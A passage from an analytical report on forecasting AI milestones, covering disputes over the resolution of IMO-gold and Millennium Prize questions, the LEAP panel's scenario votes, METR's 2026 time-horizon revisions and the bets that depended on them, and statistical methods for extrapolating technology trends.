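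Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, which avoided a choice between these versions. Traders then spent much of their time asking what the two would accept. One argued that a new model could qualify in early 2025 by solving the 2024 problems, if its developer confirmed that the model had never seen them. Another disagreed and bought 10,000 mana of No. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. He had also said that he would concede if the AI wrote its proofs in either ordinary language or a formal language that a computer can check.

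At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Google and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). Both companies kept to the students' time limits, and neither had released its model to the public. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its answers and announced its result before Google did.

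The Manifold market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Few people still doubted the score, so most of the remaining 7% was probably doubt about what Christiano and Yudkowsky would say. Commenters on the original bet disagreed about whether OpenAI's result met its terms. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also described the outcome as not clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved problem 6. But he had separately given a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, and the prediction about gold did not depend on that.

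The mathematician Terence Tao objected more broadly that a student team's results would improve greatly if its leader could give hints, let the members work together, submit only the best of several answers, or quietly withdraw after a bad day. He declined to comment on any AI result whose developers had not disclosed their method in advance. Google had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems. If a question pays out on "gold" without naming the conditions, a gold under any of these conditions counts equally.

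Other markets added conditions that changed the answer. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* covered contests in several subjects and required only a gold by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some outsiders be able to use the model. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) kept the condition that Yudkowsky disliked. The Polymarket contract, whose trades appear in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, named two organizations as its sources.

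| Question | Condition that mattered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges the gold | Price rose to 93% |
| Manifold, several subjects | An AI wins gold by the end of 2025 | Creator ruled Yes for mathematics |
| Manifold, public access | People outside the company can run the AI | Creator ruled No on 29 July 2025 |
| Metaculus | The AI is open source | Stayed open |
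| Polymarket | The IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won | Yes shares fell to 0.1 cents |

A trader objected to the No ruling on public access because researchers had just reported that a publicly available Google model could solve five of the problems with the right prompting. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled many answers, and joked that the best prompt would contain the solutions. An independent evaluation had found no public model close to gold. The creator promised to pay Yes bettors double their lost winnings if the same prompting method reached gold or near-gold in 2026 with the same models. This is a good example of a ruling by a question's creator because it followed the question's purpose, which was to test models without help from people who knew the answers, and because the creator gave reasons that others could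 check.

Polymarket's rule was less sensible. Its first sentence said the market would resolve Yes if any AI "gets a gold medal", but the two sources it named used narrower criteria. The AIMO Prize, run by the trading firm XTX Markets, offers $5 million to the first AI that reaches gold standard in an approved competition. To win its smaller prizes, teams must publish their code, data and model parameters, which leading AI companies rarely do. A company's AI could therefore solve every problem at the Olympiad without either source declaring a winner. The market attracted about $1 million of trading and, judging by its final price, resolved No. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the same two organizations.

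Polymarket used the rule again for 2026. Before that year's contest, Yes shares traded at 82 cents, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. Several AI systems then scored a perfect 42, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), but the price on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* fell to between 15 and 22 cents, probably because traders had read the rule closely. Only about $10,000 was traded, but anyone who took the price as the chance that an AI could reach a gold-medal score would have been badly misled.

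### Proofs, credit and prizes

Questions about research mathematics also raise the problem of who deserves credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

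Questions about whether a proof exists are the easiest to settle, especially when a computer can check the argument, but they must specify exactly what has to be proved. The Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force in a proof that solutions break down, so OpenAI's result fits it. A question about the equations with no outside force would have stayed open until 20 November, when the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of that case.

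Credit is harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel whether AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem, and both Navier–Stokes proofs seem to meet that standard. A question about whether an AI had solved one without human mathematical help would be much harder to resolve. According to a September 2026 Live Science report, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. The dispute is about what people knew and when, so checking the proof cannot settle it. That would require examining messages and records that the companies may not want to publish.

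A question about whether the Clay Institute will award the prize has a clear source but can take years to resolve. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, followed by at least two years in which mathematicians come to accept the result. If a journal published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in June 2027, the institute could not award the prize before June 2029. Its only earlier award came in 2010, for the proof of the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman posted in 2002 and 2003. Even a trader who was certain that the new proof was correct should therefore pay almost nothing for a contract on an award by the end of 2028.

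Forecasters run into similar problems when they judge their own predictions. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence gave AI about a 20% chance of being able to write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal by the end of the year. By August AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told the forecaster that the systems could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She called the result ambiguous but thought that AI had beaten her forecast in spirit. She had also given AI about an 80% chance of being able to organize a child's birthday party, and asked two AI models whether this had happened yet. One answer was that it probably had but nobody had documented it, and the other was that it probably had not.

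### Letting a later panel decide

Some questions are so broad that no single event could settle them. The institute gave the LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

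The institute first reported these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. In November 2025, critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a poll analyst might expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure the candidate will win.

Two imaginary panelists show the difference. Ana thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so dramatic that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does, so on average she expects "rapid" to get 23% of the votes. Ben is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", 49% "moderate" and 28% "slow". Both answer 23%, but Ana gives "rapid" a 23% chance of being the panel's most popular choice, while Ben gives it no chance.

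Ana's answer also depends on how she understands the question. If she reports the most likely vote instead of the average one, she will answer zero. If her probability of dramatic progress rose from 49% to 51%, the most likely vote would jump from zero to 100%.

The critics also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. A panelist who expected less still had to choose one of the three scenarios. One of the report's authors replied that the "best match" wording covered such cases, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagree that much about the present, their votes in 2030 will partly reflect how they read the descriptions.

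By early December the institute had corrected the report and its online summary to show that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The author defended the format itself, because a future vote lets the institute score forecasts and reward accuracy on a question that no measurement can answer. That is an advantage, but panelists have to predict other people's opinions, much as UMA voters do.

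### How much error bad rulings add

These disputes are a small share of all questions. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Polymarket settles about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi nearly 5,000, so a few are bound to go wrong. It attributes almost all of the famous cases to honest disagreements about ambiguous rules, since nobody can write a rule for every possible event. It also discusses a suggestion to have language models list many unusual cases in advance, though a model could make mistakes too.

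Nobody appears to have published a measured error rate for market resolutions. Counting disputed markets would also understate the problem for traders, because several of the best-known disputes involved unusually large sums.

If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated but a random share e of all questions resolve the wrong way, events that the forecaster gives a probability p will appear to happen with frequency p + e(1 − 2p). The expected Brier score for those events rises by e(2p − 1)². The table assumes e = 2%, which is probably much too high.

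| Forecast | Apparent frequency | Brier score without errors | Brier score with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 69.2% | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| 95% | 93.2% | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 0.010 | 0.029 |

At 70% the distortion is less than one percentage point, far smaller than the 7-point standard error for the record of 40 questions discussed earlier. The distortion is larger for more confident forecasts, and at 99% the Brier score nearly triples. Anyone comparing forecasters on questions with near-certain answers should therefore check the rulings before drawing conclusions from small differences.

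Mistakes about AI milestones are unlikely to be random, though. Requirements for open code, public access or an official certificate can all turn an achievement into a No, and they rarely turn a failure into a Yes. Many of these No rulings are correct under the rules, so counting mistaken rulings would miss them. If there is a 90% chance that an AI will reach a milestone, and an 80% chance that the named source will recognize it if it does, a well-informed trader should pay 72 cents for a Yes share. That price accurately forecasts the ruling but is 18 points below the chance that the AI reaches the milestone. Averaging ten markets that rely on the same source would not remove the gap.

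## One family of questions followed through 2026: how long a task can AI complete?

Many forecasts for 2026 depend on a single number, METR's estimate of the length of task an AI system can complete, known as the system's time horizon. METR's estimates cover models going back to 2019, so forecasters have a trend to extend. METR changed its calculation method three times in 2026, while people had open bets on the number.

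### From human working times to a time horizon

A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. The AI's own working time is not counted, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

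METR runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defined the X% time horizon as the length of task that a model completes about X% of the time. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

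where k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, close to what METR found for one model in May 2026. Then k is about 0.85, and the curve predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks, 64% of eight-hour tasks and 24% of 64-hour tasks.

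These are averages over tasks that vary a lot. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because each one is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. It also found that AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an AI can do a programmer's daily work.

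### Three ways to extend the 2025 record

Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the end of 2025, with a 50% horizon of 4.8 hours. The table projects that figure forward 13 months, from the model's release in late November 2025 to the end of 2026.

| Assumption | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2026 adds as many hours as 2025 did | about 9 hours |
| The horizon doubles every 7 months | about 17 hours |
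| The horizon doubles every 4 months | about 46 hours |

A forecaster could defend either doubling time from the same data. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The whole record contains more data, but the recent figures are more relevant if the trend has changed. Over 13 months, the choice of doubling time changes the forecast task length by a factor of more than two and a half.

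The starting point was uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 21 hours, and a seven-month doubling time turns those bounds into 7 and 77 hours. METR's published number is easier to forecast than this range suggests, because the next measurement would share many of the same tasks and errors.

### What forecasters expected

Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence and works at METR, made her forecast on 14 January. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She gave a 20% chance each to less than about 15 hours and more than about 40.

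Play-money traders came to a similar view. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* lets them bet on whether METR's longest published horizon will exceed each of a series of thresholds from 6 to 50 hours. Around 1 February, traders gave a 53% chance to more than 20 hours and 45% to more than 21, so their median was a little over 20 hours. The market had only 30 traders.

A comment on the market reported a rough poll of METR staff. Twelve people gave an average chance of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% for 32 hours. Both averages are conditional on METR still publishing something comparable by the end of the year.

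| Forecast | Median | Above 16 hours | Above 32 hours | Above 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 14 January | 24 hours | | | 20% |
| Manifold, about 1 February | 20 hours | 71% | 23% | 14% |
| METR staff | about 22 hours (interpolated) | 68% | 29% | |

The horizon has to double about every six months to get from 4.8 hours to 20 in 13 months. To reach Cotra's median, it would have to double every five and a half months. Both rates are closer to the long-run pace than to the recent one.

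That is surprising in the traders' case, because METR had just published a new estimate of 131 days for the doubling time since 2023. Extending that trend from METR's revised figure for Opus 4.5 gives about 45 hours at the end of 2026, and traders gave only a 9% chance to anything longer. A doubling time of 161 days, the slow end of METR's interval, still gives 30 hours. Traders were probably cautious partly because they were unsure whether METR could measure such long tasks.

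### New tasks move old numbers

The 131-day estimate came from the first of the year's three changes, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released on 29 January. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but this had a fairly small effect.

The additional long tasks reduced the uncertainty. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 21 hours to 12. But the estimates for the same models also changed.

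| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time measured from 2023 onward dropped from 165 days to 131. Measured from 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.

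These revisions changed the meaning of bets that people had already made. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* is a bet on the longest horizon of any model released by 31 August. Its creator chose the possible answers to match different doubling times, starting from GPT-5's 2.28 hours in August 2025. From that starting point, 16 hours meant a doubling every 4.5 months and 24 hours meant one every 3.7 months. From GPT-5's revised horizon of 3.57 hours, they mean doublings about every 5.8 and 4.6 months. A trader who was sure that the horizon was doubling every five months should have bet on less than 16 hours under the old tasks and more than 16 under the new ones.

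In early February, traders put the chance of 16 hours or more at 21%. Extending METR's new trend since 2023 gave about 23 hours by the end of August, so these traders were also betting on a slowdown.

### The record outgrows the test

On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra puts its horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice the previous model's. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

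On 5 March Cotra withdrew her January forecast. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she found the individual results hard to dismiss. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours. She thought that after ten more months of fast progress, AI agents were unlikely to still be failing at half of all 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

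Cotra also doubted that the measure would still make sense at that length. Debugging a program has to be done by one person because each step depends on the last, but a project that would take someone a month can usually be split among several people. If every long project could be split into shorter tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and its time horizon would have no clear limit. Cotra thinks long projects probably can't be fully split this way, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

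The more immediate problem was a shortage of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. A model with a 50% chance on each of five tasks will solve four or five of them 19% of the time and look much better than it is. It is equally likely to solve one or none and look much worse. Running each task six times helps less than adding tasks, because a model often gets the same result on every run.

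Because there are so few failures to work from, the choice of statistical method also matters more. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons and raises the 80% horizons.

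In April, the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR would find Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos, significantly better than Opus 4.5, but that the intervals would be too wide to separate it from Opus 4.6. On 8 May METR listed an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies entirely inside the one Cotra gives for Opus 4.6, so the post was right that the intervals could not separate the two models. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

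### A survey overtaken before it closed

The Mythos result also arrived in the middle of a LEAP survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the panel for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's median for the end of the year.

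Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires doubling about every seven months, almost exactly the long-run rate. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours.

The panel also forecast when AI would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. These dates imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes one and a quarter doublings, or about nine months at the long-run rate. Even if the experts meant the first day of 2030, their medians allow three years, or 29 months per doubling. The two medians may come from different experts, but a panel that expected the exponential trend to continue would have given a date in 2027.

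### What METR reported in November

On 20 November METR published results on a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

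If a work week is 40 hours, the record grew about eightfold in the twelve months after Opus 4.5, which is three doublings, or one every four months. A four-month doubling time predicted 39 hours by late November, a seven-month doubling time predicted 16, and linear growth predicted about 9.

A doubling every 3.6 months amounts to tenfold growth in a year. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that rate from METR's January data and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of AI companies' computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

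Most of the early forecasts were therefore too low. A horizon of 40 hours was at the top of Cotra's January range. Manifold traders had given an 18% chance of a horizon above 36 hours, and METR's staff a 29% chance of one above 32 hours. Cotra's revised guess of more than 100 hours looks too high so far, although she had in mind software tasks like those in the old set.

This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it may seem. All the forecasts were about the same number, so the three low medians count as one miss, and events with an 18% chance happen fairly often. METR's staff did little better than the traders. If the November figure counts, their average Brier score on the 16-hour and 32-hour thresholds is 0.30, against 0.34 for the market. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give, entirely because of the 32-hour threshold.

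The 40-hour figure is also much less certain than the growth rate. Faisal notes that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times affect METR's results. If the human times were all too high, or all too low, by as much as two people's times typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, a range that runs from the seven-month forecast almost to Cotra's revised guess. The doubling time changed by at most 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

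ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and bias the estimated growth rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that older tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes, so models could pass through that range quickly without improving much. By 2026 the leading models were well past this range, so this effect can't explain the growth from 5 hours to 40.

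### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

The November report also covered tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers to use, and staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on test design, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to show how fast models are improving at them.

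Figures from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google on their employees' real tasks with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google, which imply extrapolated horizons of about 9 hours and 6 hours.

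Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do. The comparison confirms METR's earlier warning against reading a 40-hour horizon as a week of unsupervised office work. It is weaker evidence against the growth rate, because a horizon can be far shorter on messy tasks and still double just as fast. Naam argues that growth is slower too, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. The data cover only four months at one company, but they measure something closer to what most people want to know.

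The 6 to 9 hours are extrapolations, not METR measurements. If they are roughly right, the LEAP medians for the end of 2026 were too low by about half.

### What happens to the open bets

METR's changes affected three Manifold markets differently, because their creators had planned for different problems. The third, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, copies a question from a forecasting survey by AI Digest.

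| Market | What it pays on | Rule if METR changes its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50% horizon in 2026 | Every threshold below METR's longest figure | None |
| Best horizon by August 2026 | METR's headline figure for models released by 31 August | Void if METR stops publishing a headline figure and its new tests are too different to compare |
| Doubling time in 2026 | A line fitted to record-setting models | Use the new tasks if they are a "clear successor" of comparable difficulty |

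The market on the best horizon in 2026 runs to 31 December. It resolves on the longest horizon "as measured by METR", so on a plain reading the November figure counts. But a press summary that says "about a work week" can't settle the bet, because a 40-hour work week falls exactly on one of the market's thresholds. At 39 hours the ">36h" answer would resolve YES and ">40h" would resolve NO, while at 41 hours both would resolve YES.

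The missing void clause should also have lowered its prices. In the poll, METR's staff put the chance of a clear, comparable result at only about 60%. Manifold returns the stakes if a market is voided, so with a void clause the staff's 68% for more than 16 hours would have been a fair price. Without one, ">16h" resolves No if METR gives up before publishing such a figure, so the fair price could be as low as 0.6 × 68%, or 41%. The actual price was 71%, so traders either trusted METR to solve the problem or had not thought about it.

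The same market allows early payment once METR publishes a figure above a threshold, which is risky if METR later corrects that figure. If METR had published 15 hours and then cut it by 20%, the record would have fallen to 12 hours after ">14h" had already paid out.

Trading in the August market was due to end on 31 October, three weeks before METR released the new tasks. In August the latest entry in METR's public log was still Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. That rules out the lower answers but fits both "16 to 24 hours" and "24 hours or more". The void clause doesn't clearly help, because it applies only if METR drops its headline result and switches to very different tests. METR had done neither by then. It had kept a headline result but warned that it was unreliable, a situation the clause doesn't mention. The creator could use METR's lowest figure and choose "16 to 24 hours", but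 the rules don't require it.

The doubling-time market has the most careful wording. It names a judge, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and a formula. For each new record, the formula fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of all record-setting models from the previous 12 months. One trader worked out that the market could have resolved at 3.7 months even if METR had published nothing after Opus 4.6. The rules also let Lifland include a model released in 2026 but measured later by METR. This matters because METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model and skips some.

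Lifland still has to decide whether the new tasks are comparable in difficulty to old ones of the same length, which is hard to check because most of the human times are estimates. The decision may not change the payout, since METR's reported 3.6 months and the trader's 3.7 both fall in the answer "3.5 to 4 months", which traders gave a 17% chance in early March. But the market's formula covers a particular set of models and may not produce METR's figure. A result just 3% lower than METR's, well within the variation that ErnestScribbler found, would fall below 3.5 months and pay a different group of traders.

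## What past trends say about extending a curve

The forecasts of METR's time horizon differed mainly in which curve people extended. Most of these curves have one of three shapes. In the formulas below, a is the starting value and t is the time since the start.

- **Exponential:** a × 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time.
- **Logistic, or S-shaped:** L / (1 + (L/a − 1) × e^(−rt)), where L is a ceiling and r sets the speed. The curve looks almost exponential at first and flattens as it nears L.
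- **Superexponential:** a × (1 − t/T)^(−k), where k sets the steepness. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the value becomes infinite at time T.

All three columns below start at 5 hours and double in the first four months. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 200 hours. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Months from start | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
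|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 19.5 | 20 | 21.7 |
| 12 | 36 | 40 | 52 |
| 24 | 131 | 320 | 2,075 |
| 36 | 189 | 2,560 | 19 million |

After eight months, the highest curve is 11% above the lowest. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and an interval that wide would not be enough to distinguish the curves even after a year. A year later, the highest is 16 times the lowest.

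A logistic curve's ceiling is hard to see early because, at a tenth of the ceiling, the curve's proportional growth rate is still only 10% lower than it would be without one. A superexponential curve is also hard to recognize early. On a logarithmic graph, an exponential is a straight line, and a superexponential's departure from that line at first grows roughly with the square of time, so a record half as long shows about a quarter of the bend.

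Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curve shapes to METR's results. The four curves fit about equally well but gave very different dates for when AI would be able to complete long tasks.

| Shape of growth | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (came out faster than exponential) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
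| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A commenter from METR objected that results going back to 2019 would probably favor the exponential or a curve that grows slightly faster. Moss added the older models and still got nearly equal fits, although the longer record had a kink that no smooth curve followed well.

### A curve that becomes infinite

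If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months. The total never exceeds 4 / 0.1, or 40 months, however many doublings it includes. The first ten take 26 months, the next ten take nine, and the ten after that take about three.

The forecasting model has to fail before month 40. The 22nd doubling would take 13 days, about as long as METR needs to test a single AI model. By then, a time horizon that started at 5 hours would have passed 10 million hours, or roughly 5,000 years of one person's work. Companies would also have to train each new system faster than the last, eventually in minutes.

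A time horizon could, in principle, be infinite. If a system succeeded at more than half of the tasks at every length, METR's curve would never fall to 50%, so the horizon would have no finite value. This would be a limit of the measure, and the system could still fail at many tasks.

The date at which the curve becomes infinite also depends heavily on the assumed speed-up. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the curve becomes infinite after 80 months instead of 40. Yet the first three doublings take 11.4 months instead of 10.8, so a forecaster would have to detect a 17-day difference over most of a year to tell which date applies. When Moss fitted a curve of this type to METR's results, the estimated date stayed close to the starting assumption.

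The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* included a superexponential curve for the 80% time horizon. According to a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the curve reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes in August, which the commenter called strong evidence against the model. The curve did rise too early, since the record was still 3.1 hours in May 2026. But a superexponential curve with a slower start would have fit the same results, so the miss is stronger evidence against the curve's parameters than against its shape.

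### Tests on other technologies

Researchers can check the habit of extending curves on technologies with longer records than AI has. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They then used hindcasting. They pretended to stand in a past year, fitted a formula to the data up to that year, and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Two of their six formulas are well known:

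Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

B, m and w are constants for each technology, and x is the number of units produced so far. Cost falls by a fixed percentage every year under Moore's law, and by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles under Wright's law.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because production usually grew exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every three years, and both laws give the same forecast. In later tests, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

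AI forecasters face the same choice between extending capability trends against time and against computing power. The choice makes little difference while computing power grows steadily, but starts to matter if companies suddenly change how much they spend on it.

The economist William Nordhaus combined the two laws in a formula that fit past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. This is a reason for caution about superexponential curves, which also fit better because they have an extra parameter. The choice among the remaining formulas mattered about a tenth as much as the choice of technology.

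### How fast the errors grow

A forecast is more useful for betting if it comes with a typical error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost,

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

where μ is the average yearly change. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually good year shifts the whole future path. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends the line from the latest value. After τ years, the expected squared error is

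K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same changes. The term τ comes from new shocks piling up. The term τ²/m comes from the mistake in the estimated growth rate, which does more damage the further the forecaster extends it. A longer record reduces this second term but can do nothing about future shocks. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

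| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts that each used five past changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tended to follow good years, and adjusting the model for this made it fit the data. Using more past changes, up to 16, reduced the errors about as much as expected if growth rates are stable. For solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, the method gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

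METR's record starts in 2019, so a forecaster at the end of 2025 had about six yearly changes. If growth in a typical year differs from the average by a factor of 1.5 (an invented figure), the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.8 after one year, 3 after three and 4.9 after five. If the median forecast for three years ahead is 100 hours, a contract that pays $1 for more than 200 hours is worth about 27 cents, though someone who took the 100 hours as certain would pay nothing for it.

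Errors in dates are smaller than these factors suggest because growth is fast. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecast that misses it by a factor of three is about six months early or late.

The formula is probably too optimistic for AI. The fastest improver in the sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while METR's record horizon grew roughly eightfold in the year to November 2026. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear power, so their sample can't show how often a promising trend stops. They also cite long-run studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially, so even Moore's law may hold only for periods of up to about 50 years.

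### Experts against extended trends

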